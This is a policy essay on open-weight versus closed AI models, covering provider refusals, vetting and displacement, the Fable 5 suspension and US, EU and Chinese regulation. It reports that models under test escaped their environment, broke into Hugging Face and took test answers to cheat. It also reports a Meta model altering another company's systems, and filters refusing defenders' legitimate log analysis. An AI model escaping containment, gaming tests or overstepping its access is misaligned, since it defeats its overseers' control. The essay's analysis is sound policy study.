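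A refusal doesn't always make an attacker switch models. The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies kept rewording flagged requests, which was evidently easier than setting up a different model. If closed models' safeguards improve until rewording hardly ever works, more attackers could move to open-weight models, even if the capability gap between open and closed models stays the same.

Attackers can also combine models. Deepwatch, a security company, describes a campaign by suspected Chinese state operators against government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. The operators used DeepSeek V4-Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. If Claude Code ran on Claude, they depended on a closed model for part of the work, and Anthropic could have cut off their access. If it ran on DeepSeek, Anthropic supplied only the program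 around the model and would not have processed the requests.

Refusing an attacker access to a closed model achieves less if the attacker also uses an open-weight one. An attacker who already has an open-weight model working doesn't need to switch after losing the closed one, so *s* is effectively 1. Suppose the attacker would do 100 units of harm with both models and 90 with the open-weight model alone. Refusing access to the closed model then prevents only 10 units. The closed model's provider may also find the attack harder to recognise, because the open-weight model can do the planning and leave the closed one with steps that look harmless by themselves.

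### What can investigators see?

Investigators learned about several of these attacks because the attackers, or their agents, were careless. The Zhuhai hacker's agent accidentally put the hacker's home folder on the internet, including session logs and lists of targets. The attacker in South Korea left folders of AI session records open, and had used the same tools to write a résumé. One of Vapor Panda's servers intermittently exposed its agents' transcripts. If these attackers had been more careful, their victims might still have discovered the break-ins, but investigators would have found it much harder to identify the models involved.

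When attackers host a model themselves, no provider has logs of what it did, which removes another source of evidence. Published cases therefore probably understate self-hosting, and even a small difference in the chance of discovery can greatly distort how common it appears.

Suppose investigators identify the model in 40% of attacks that use a provider and 5% of attacks that use a self-hosted model. If they publish 20 provider cases and one self-hosted case, self-hosting seems to account for about 5% of attacks. The true totals would be around 50 and 20, so its actual share would be about 29%. If investigators could identify only 1% of self-hosted cases, the share would be two thirds. Nobody knows the detection rates, so the scarcity of known cases is only weak evidence that self-hosting is rare.

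Providers' reports can't correct this bias. Anthropic can find people who misuse Claude, but not people who run GLM-5.3 on their own servers, so its reports would cover only the attackers who still used Claude, even if most had switched to open-weight models.

Estimating *s* is harder still, because providers know whom they refused but usually can't follow them afterwards, while security companies investigate attacks without knowing who had refused the attacker. The Zhuhai case came close to meeting the standard because Unit 42 shared its findings with OpenAI, which linked them to an account it had already disabled. If providers and security companies routinely compared records like this, they would probably find more refused attackers who had moved to another service. They would still miss most of those who self-hosted carefully and have trouble telling these attackers apart from those who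 had given up.

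## What happens when a provider cuts off a lawful deployer?

Lawful deployers are easier to track after a refusal than attackers, because they have little reason to hide which model they use next. Providers have turned away lawful products since GPT-3, but a refused customer can now download a model only months behind the best. Two events in the summer of 2026 show what can happen as a result. In June, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from everyone. In July, providers' filters blocked a company investigating a break-in on its own systems.

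### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the simpler case, in July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The agent left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the security team had to separate the harmful ones from the decoys.

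Hugging Face's team first gave the log to leading closed models through their commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Agents using the model reconstructed the timeline and listed the credentials the attacker had touched, finishing in hours what the company says would usually take days. Self-hosting also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, on Hugging Face's systems.

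OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the attack on Hugging Face came from two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, during an internal test on ExploitGym. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left out its usual filters to measure their full ability. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and took test answers from Hugging Face's database, apparently to cheat. Vetting customers could not have prevented this attack, because the deployer was the provider.

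Unlike the known attacks, this case meets the standard for displacement. After providers blocked its requests, Hugging Face did the same work with a model that no provider controlled, and it gave the refusals as its reason. The evidence for the refusals is the company's own account, although OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using open-source models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies made contact. It isn't clear whose filters were responsible. Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East writes that Fable 5 was among the models that refused, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't name any.

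The refusals delayed Hugging Face somewhat but apparently did little other harm. GLM-5.2 was good enough for reading a log, which mostly means repeating short tasks thousands of times.

Most victims would have found it harder to switch. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and it had the hardware and staff to run a very large one in an emergency. Another firm could rent a suitable server by the day, but it would have to find an available one and get it working while the attacker might still be inside its network. Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to choose and check a self-hosted model before they need it.

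### Did the Fable 5 suspension push customers to open-weight models?

The June order affected many more people. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the US Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic could provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone on 12 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

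Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave weaker models the same tasks. Kimi K2.7, from the open-weight developer Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code.

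If Anthropic is right, *Ho* was about equal to *Hc* for this ability, and the order denied lawful customers something an attacker could get elsewhere. But Anthropic was defending its own product. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, so officials may have been worried about more than this one technique.

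Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the suspension. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, called the US restrictions "deeply regrettable" while pointing out how open the new model was. Z.ai had prepared the launch earlier, although it looked like a response to the suspension. *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report from 14 June, says that some subscribers had begun testing the model about two days before.

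Investors expected Z.ai to benefit. Its shares rose more than 30% the following Monday, according to Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. The analysts Gordon interviewed expected companies and governments to explore models from outside the United States, including Chinese open-weight ones. But the article names no customer that had switched, and Japan, one of its examples, suggested it might turn to OpenAI, another closed provider, for help with cybersecurity.

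The best data on what customers did come from OpenRouter, the gateway that passes requests to many models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a commentator's study of its traffic in June, concludes that GLM mostly took the share that Anthropic lost. These are some of the study's figures:

| Developer | Share of traffic, 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
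| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 points |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 points |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 points |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 points |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 points |

GLM may have drawn users from all its rivals because it was a good, cheap new model, whether or not Fable 5 was available. This explanation fits the numbers at least as well. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that nobody had suspended, lost more share than Anthropic did. GLM also gained more than twice the share Anthropic lost, so over half of its gain must have come from elsewhere.

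The size of Anthropic's loss also depends on which week it is measured from. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so the second week includes a burst of interest in a new model. Anthropic processed roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week (19.1% of about 24 trillion) and 5.63 trillion in the last, so its customers were using Claude about a fifth more after the suspension than before Fable 5 came out.

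The daily figures are more informative, and they suggest that the release of GLM-5.2 mattered more than the suspension of Fable 5. GLM-5.1, the older model, averaged about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, so GLM's share then was 1% or 2%, not zero. Its traffic fell to between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day in the three days after the suspension, and rose only on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 reached the wider market. If people who had lost Fable 5 were looking for any open-weight replacement, GLM-5.1's traffic should have risen immediately. Some may have waited for GLM-5.2, however, because the older model wasn't good enough.

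Even the customers who did switch because of the suspension usually still reached their new model through another provider or host, since OpenRouter carries no self-hosted traffic. Many didn't need to switch companies, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. *Quantitative Analysis* also cites the research firm Forrester's judgement that few businesses had built much on Fable 5 in the 72 hours it was on sale.

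A longer suspension of an established model could have had a much larger effect, and companies may now be preparing for one. Vaziri, Dekate and Sklavounakis, of the research firm Gartner, advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback to its older models and not to make their most important systems dependent on any single provider. A company could follow this advice by keeping an open-weight model ready, and the June suspension would then have prepared it to leave its provider faster after the next one.

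### Why do businesses choose open-weight models?

Many lawful companies use open-weight models without having been refused by a provider. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China gives three main reasons for adopting Chinese models: cost, customisation, and performance close to that of the best closed models. It does not list refusal by American providers as a main reason.

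Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the committees' findings on three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has used 25 Chinese model families for tasks that each cost at least $5,000 in computing.

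Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had already called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). In July, Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash's technology chief, Andy Fang, had praised a Moonshot model for its quality and price. Gordon reports that a million output tokens cost $50 on Fable 5 and $3.48 on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

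The work itself also makes refusal an unlikely explanation. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory among the companies' uses. These are ordinary tasks that any provider would be happy to support, as is the document review that Thomson Reuters is moving from Claude to a model built on Qwen. Joel Hron, the company's technology chief, justified the move by saying that businesses don't need ever larger and more expensive models (Fortune, August 2026).

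Privacy and control matter too, though they are harder to separate from price. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that the committees accept this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Airbnb and DoorDash have never paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so the committees found much of this use hard to track. Free downloads don't appear in spending data, and other companies may build open-weight models into their products without disclosing it. The public learned what Composer 2 was built on only because an independent developer worked it out.

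More than a third of the companies in a survey by the investment firm a16z still preferred closed models, and that share was growing, according to The Decoder. They cited faster improvement, data security and a shortage of staff with AI skills. If a provider refused to serve it, a company without such staff would probably switch to another closed provider or use a third-party host.

The value of vetting may depend less on why a company adopted an open-weight model than on whether it has one. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Moving from a closed model to an open-weight one is presumably about as easy. If a company already runs Qwen to save money and a provider then refuses one of its agents, the company can give the job to Qwen. By leading companies to adopt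 open-weight models, low prices therefore raise *s*, the chance that a refused deployer switches.

### Does strict vetting backfire?

Critics of strict vetting argue that it sends both careful and careless deployers to models that nobody monitors. They also argue that it takes tools away from defenders while attackers keep their own.

The first depends on how much good the provider would have done by keeping the customer. Suppose a deployer's agent would cause harm *H* if nobody watched it, and a provider that kept the customer would prevent a share *c* of that harm through monitoring. If the open-weight model is as capable as the closed one, then *Hc* = (1 − *c*) × *H* and *Ho* = *H*. The harm averted by a refusal becomes

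*V* = (1 − *c* − *s*) × *H*.

Refusing deployers therefore does more harm than serving them when *c* + *s* is greater than 1, where *c* is the share of harm the provider can prevent while serving them and *s* is the share of refused deployers who switch. If half switch, refusal does more harm when the provider could have prevented more than half of the harm by serving them. If 90% switch, preventing more than 10% is enough.

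For careful deployers, the result hardly matters, because *H* is small. The restocking firm's agent keeps its limits when it moves to a self-hosted model, so it is about as safe as before. The argument mainly concerns careless deployers, whose agents lack such limits. If they switch to a less capable open-weight model, their agents won't necessarily do less harm, because the model may make more mistakes.

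Providers probably wouldn't prevent much of the harm, since they can't check most of an agent's limits and their models flagged very little of the work of the hacker who broke into at least 14 companies. If *c*, the share of harm they would prevent, is that low, refusals backfire only if almost every refused deployer switches to an open-weight model. The argument that refusals backfire will get stronger as monitoring improves.

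The argument about defenders has better evidence, because Hugging Face is a documented example. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a company under attack can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or have its account flagged. Open models, he said, "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Attackers already use agents and ignore guardrails, and Delangue thinks open source is the fastest way to give every defender the same abilities.

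Delangue said this the day before OpenAI identified its own models as the attacker, and the discovery changes what the case shows. The attacker was unrestricted because a closed provider had reduced its own models' safeguards, not because a criminal had escaped vetting. Hugging Face had noted that the attacker might be using a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Whichever model the attacker used, the filters blocked the defenders but not the attacker.

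David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, went further. Forlini quotes him as arguing that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. This seems right for reading logs, because a refusal prevents almost nothing if an attacker can do the same task with GLM-5.2. It doesn't follow for building exploits, because the best closed models were far better at that than GLM-5.2 in July. But a request often doesn't show which task the customer has in mind, and a filter strict enough to stop people building exploits will also stop some people reading logs.

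Anthropic openly accepts this trade-off. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. To end the suspension in June, it added a classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so a programmer usually gets a weaker answer and stays with Anthropic. This reduces the effect on ordinary work, unless Opus 4.8 also refuses.

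Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, draws a more limited conclusion from the Hugging Face case and opposes an outright US ban on foreign open-weight models. Uren argues that open-weight models fill a gap left by American developers because they are cheaper, easy to keep in-house and capable at security work. But Uren also expects someone to strip the safeguards from each new release and use it to do harm, and thinks open-weight models will soon be capable of an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Hugging Face also cautions that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

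### Can trusted access solve the problem for defenders?

A provider could keep its filters for the public and lift them for defenders it has vetted. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face after the attack by adding the company to the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In principle, this answers the argument about defenders without helping attackers.

Yadav objects that nobody can list the critical organisations in advance. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to a test, which no one drawing up such a list would have foreseen. Adding one victim to the list after an attack doesn't help the next victim. Yadav also says that the list would cover few organisations in developing countries, so a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to rely on whatever tools are public. He recommends that most countries build their cyber defences on open models.

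The programmes have widened since then. Any organisation can now apply to Anthropic's lowest cyber tier, which covers incident response, before it is attacked. This takes advance preparation, but so does following Hugging Face's advice to keep a self-hosted model ready, and applying costs much less than running an eight-GPU server. Small organisations with no security staff are unlikely to do either.

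The June suspension exposed a weakness in trusted access, because the directive cut off the vetted partners who used Mythos 5 along with everyone else. Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government approved access again for a set of American organisations, but at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners at home and abroad. A defender who had passed every check could still lose the model overnight, but could keep using an open-weight model they had saved. Some defenders will also refuse to send stolen credentials to an outside company, whatever level of access it gives them.

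These are good reasons for a defender to have both a vetted closed model and a self-hosted one. The closed model is likely to be better at finding and fixing flaws in ordinary times, when a short interruption does little damage. The self-hosted model is a backup for emergencies and for data that must stay inside the organization.

### Do public models help defenders as much as attackers?

Trusted access concerns what providers should do about their own models, but Delangue also claims that publishing capable models helps defence overall, because a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, calls this overstated. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and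 a hospital can't. He concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. Hugging Face benefited from the same permissiveness that alarms SaferAI. Stronger safety training wouldn't reliably block harmful uses while allowing ones like Hugging Face's, because users can undo it. According to figures from the House report cited in Bot Mutiny, the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after modifications costing an estimated $4,400.

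Papadatos's point about speed is persuasive for hospitals but less persuasive as a general claim. A hospital usually waits for its suppliers to repair their software, and a better model doesn't shorten that wait much unless the suppliers use it too. Hugging Face controlled its own systems, so it could close the route the agent had used and rebuild the affected machines quickly. Public models probably help defenders like Hugging Face a lot and slow-moving institutions very little, and attackers can choose which to attack.

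The release of GLM-5.3 partly tested whether publishing the weights of a model roughly as capable as Mythos would cause serious harm. In early autumn, when the weights had been public for over a month, Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out with open weights in April. His argument directly challenged people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals "would be an actual disaster".

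A wave of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert now doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive and difficult change coming in how the industry handles software. But finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for example, still needed a victim to visit a website the attacker had prepared.

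The evidence from October is inconclusive. A defender may have found a published flaw first, so a surge in disclosures can reflect successful defence as well as danger. Open-weight models' contribution is also unclear, since closed models were finding many flaws too. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that cyberattack responders were under strain, and takes this as a sign that the system was working. Those responders often have to examine live attack code, as Hugging Face did, so mistaken refusals probably do more harm in a month like that than in a quiet one.

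## What else can limit an agent that no provider watches?

An agent on a self-hosted model still depends on other people. A developer had to publish the weights, a website had to store them, and a cloud company may be renting out the machine. The agent also needs email accounts, websites and payment cards to have much effect outside that machine. Somebody could act at each of these points, though few of them could tell whether the agent has limits:

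| Point | Who could act | What they could do | What a determined deployer can do | Can they tell a bounded agent from an unbounded one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer or its government | Delay the weights, withhold them or train some abilities out | Use another model or modify this one | No, because the agent doesn't exist yet |
| Model-sharing sites | The site | Remove a model | Find another copy | No |
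| Third-party hosts | The host | Refuse a customer, scan traffic, ration requests | Change hosts or self-host | Only by running time and volume |
| Rented hardware | The cloud company | Check identity, look for unusual use | Rent through somebody else or buy hardware | Barely |
| Websites and other services | The service | Require agents to identify themselves, limit each account | Pass the agent off as a person | Only for limits the service sets itself |
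| Payments | Banks and payment companies | Cap or decline spending | Find another way to pay | Yes, for spending |
| The deployer | Courts and regulators | Inspect the agent, award damages, impose fines | Stay anonymous or abroad | Yes, but usually after the harm |

Zhang describes the usual strategy as stacking imperfect safeguards like slices of Swiss cheese, so that one covers the holes in another. This works less well if the same people can get past every safeguard. If three checks each stop half of harmful deployers and fail independently, 12.5% of those deployers get past all three. But suppose a fifth of them are skilled enough to get past any check, and each check independently stops 62.5% of the rest, which is still half overall. Then about 24% get past all three, and most of those are the skilled ones.

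### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safety controls. Axios reported that selected security partners could use it in controlled environments in the meantime. Z.ai also opened a website about the security flaws its models had found. The company claimed more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. Maintainers of open-source projects could ask for a GLM model to scan their code.

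The delay seems to have applied only to the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscription and API prices at launch, so ordinary customers could probably use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai during the two-week wait. In that time Z.ai had all the powers of a provider and could also have cancelled the weights' release.

That last option makes a delay more than a short head start for defenders, but only if some test result would have led Z.ai to use it. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. Such a framework would normally state which results stop a release. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the two weeks were a real test or a fixed waiting period.

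Any work Z.ai did on the model's refusals probably gave little protection, since the House committees estimated that undoing most of them costs about $4,400. Repairs to other people's software last longer, because nobody can undo them by modifying the model. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modified and used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their registration rules for as long as they offer their most capable cyber models.

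Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after the announcement that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier, but the warning may still be right. A delay doesn't address it, because every deployer waits the same two weeks, whether its plans are legitimate or criminal.

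### Who decides when a model is safe to publish?

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a tiered approach in which developers widen access to a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks, rather than on a timetable. They could release a weak model's weights openly from the start, but might limit a more dangerous model to vetted researchers or an API.

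The proposal needs developers to agree, and they don't. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Suppose five developers have equally capable models and each has an independent 80% chance of withholding its weights. The chance that all five withhold them is only 33% (0.8⁵), and one release is enough to give deployers the ability.

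Evidence of safety is also hard to define. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A strict rule requiring developers to rule out such dangers would therefore keep nearly every leading model closed, while a looser rule would depend on judgement. British and American government bodies have recognised restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards, but Zhang finds no clear mechanism that would trigger such a restriction.

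Casper and colleagues review technical options between an API and a full release. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. The developer takes part in every step, so it could still count requests and refuse them, much as an API provider does. But exchanging data between the two machines delays each token, and a user might be able to reconstruct the hidden part. A developer could also lock a model to particular secure hardware, but this would be expensive and suit only a few uses. Or it could publish the model in encrypted form and keep control over its inputs, but current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.2 has 744 billion.

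### Safeguards inside the weights

Since a self-hosting deployer can switch off any separate filter, researchers have looked for protections built into the model that are hard to remove. The most promising is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

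Such models also resist attempts to teach them the missing material. Researchers measure this resistance in steps of further training, each of which is one small adjustment to the weights:

| Protection | How much further training it withstands |
|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training, or removing knowledge after training | Often only dozens of steps |
| Best protections added after training, when outside teams test them | Several hundred steps |
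| Filtering the data before training | Thousands of steps |

Casper and colleagues note that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training material might be harder for an attacker, but nobody knows yet how much that would slow them down. Developers also rarely check whether their models can be retrained to cause harm. When Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported trying to retrain it for harmful purposes before release.

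Filtering doesn't always work. One attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective, and filtering seems to be better at removing a whole scientific field than a niche topic or a habit such as complying with harmful requests. Filtering also didn't stop the model in O'Brien's experiment from answering questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a text containing the answers. This is a serious weakness for an agent with a web browser, although a model that knows nothing about a field may be worse at finding and using the right text. No one had tested this properly in large models.

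Hacking is an especially hard case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. GLM-5.3 also got better at building exploits by practicing in controlled environments, so removing hacking manuals from its training text would probably not have prevented that improvement. Z.ai could have skipped the practice, but then the model would have been less useful for finding flaws in Linux.

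The cost of removing a safeguard protects people less than it appears to, because one person can pay it and share the modified model with everyone else. Stripping the refusals from GLM-5.3 costs $4,400, about a fifth of the cheapest month's rent for a server that can run it. If 100 others download the modified model, the cost falls to $44 each. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards already exist. Making safeguards harder to remove would therefore mostly delay the first modified copy.

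Careful deployers can add protection outside the model. The French company Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. The restocking firm could use it to replace some of the screening it lost when it left Anthropic's API. But neither a filter nor a gap in the model's knowledge limits how long an agent runs or what it spends. For example, an agent whose model was trained without information about pathogens can still sign a five-year supply contract.

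### Does the US government review open-weight models?

The United States has a review process for new models, but it is voluntary and apparently covers only closed ones. A June 2026 executive order asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, the order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

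The White House then wrote a framework for these reviews and kept it private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing several people briefed on White House meetings, that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. The framework reportedly also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports much the same from its own sources, and adds that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. In a later lawsuit, according to Bot Mutiny, the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found on the subject, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July.

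In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the exclusion makes no sense. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should exempt 1.2 from the tests 1.1 would face.

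Casper and colleagues recommend testing what an open-weight model can do once its safeguards are gone. The result would be informative whatever users did to the model later, and it is what a government would most need to know before an irreversible release. Such tests also answer the usual objection that testing an open-weight model is pointless because criminals will use a modified copy without the safeguards. They are a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can defeat closed models' safeguards too, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. That is true but doesn't quite meet the objection, since a provider can repair a closed model afterwards.

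American courts might object to a review that could end in a ban, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to require permission before people publish something. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post on dri.es, would let the government block a release only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. That condition might now be met for models that can build exploits, but it would be difficult to show for most models.

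Zhang notes that California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage risk, but that governments have mostly not required specific technical safeguards.

### How do the EU and China treat open models?

The EU's AI Act covers open-weight models directly. It exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because its licence requires some companies to negotiate a separate agreement. The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". Developers of those models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can fine these developers from August 2026.

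The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token. With GLM-5.2's 39 billion active parameters, the threshold would be reached at

10²⁵ / (6 × 39 × 10⁹) ≈ 43 trillion tokens.

A mixture-of-experts model can therefore be good at hacking and still fall below the threshold if its developer trained it on somewhat less text. The Commission can still designate such a model, but only if it becomes aware of the model.

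A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Özcan and colleagues report that the code advises the same core safety measures for open and closed models. Because developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release, it emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. Mistral reportedly committed to it. These duties fall on developers, and if a developer ignores them, a deployer who has already downloaded its model can still run it.

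China's choices matter most for now, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but they focus on areas like content control and intellectual property. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government hasn't decided how to balance openness against security. Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July 2026 speech, but his next point was about risk and keeping AI controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Many observers still took his encouragement of open source as settling the question.

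Webster is confident that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights. It evidently did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open models bring China foreign users, goodwill and a way to undercut expensive American rivals, and they help start-ups that have too few chips to serve everyone themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead the government to restrict open weights, because anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to get past identity checks and surveillance, whatever model they use. A cyber threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to prompt restrictions.

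Webster wrote this in mid-August. The Chinese government didn't publicly intervene when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks later, even though the model is close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. It may still intervene for other reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions would widen the capability gap for foreign deployers without any action by Washington or Brussels, but they would affect only future models.

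### Could a ban work after release?

MacCarthy argues that a review needs the threat of a ban behind it, and that governments could enforce a ban. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run models on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would push a dangerous model onto the dark web, where ordinary companies wouldn't go. MacCarthy compares such a ban to gun control, which many countries enforce even though some criminals keep their guns.

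The comparison works for people who need convenience. Among opportunists and ordinary firms, a ban would lower *s*, the chance in the earlier formula that a refused deployer switches. It would make little difference to a gang that has already saved the file, apart from forcing it to avoid large cloud companies. A ban would also have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in, unless the law exempted defenders. MacCarthy favours banning only open models that fail a safety review, and admits that foreign companies and servers are the real problem. To address that, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical risks, which both countries have some reason to want.

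Even a willing site would struggle to find every copy of a banned model. Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face have trouble identifying models that break their existing rules. Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. Testing each for one hour would take a single GPU about 23 years, or a hundred GPUs about twelve weeks, and people would keep uploading new ones. Researchers are developing ways to recognise a model's ancestry from its weights alone, which could let a site find renamed or modified copies without testing what each one does. A site can't learn from a model's ancestry how much an agent built on it may spend or how long it may run.

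Export controls face a similar limit. According to Lawfare, the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Customers abroad who lost access to the American models could therefore switch to models that no American company controlled.

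Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish. A chokepoint is something many people depend on and only a few companies hold, such as unpublished weights, access to a hosted model or advanced chips. Just Security's *Blanket Bans on Software Exports Are Not the Solution* likewise predicts that controls on open-source models would be porous, and favors matching how each model is released to its risks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) goes further and argues that governments should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims and have serious unintended harms. It argues that companies that provide access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. For open-weight models, those companies would mainly be third-party hosts.

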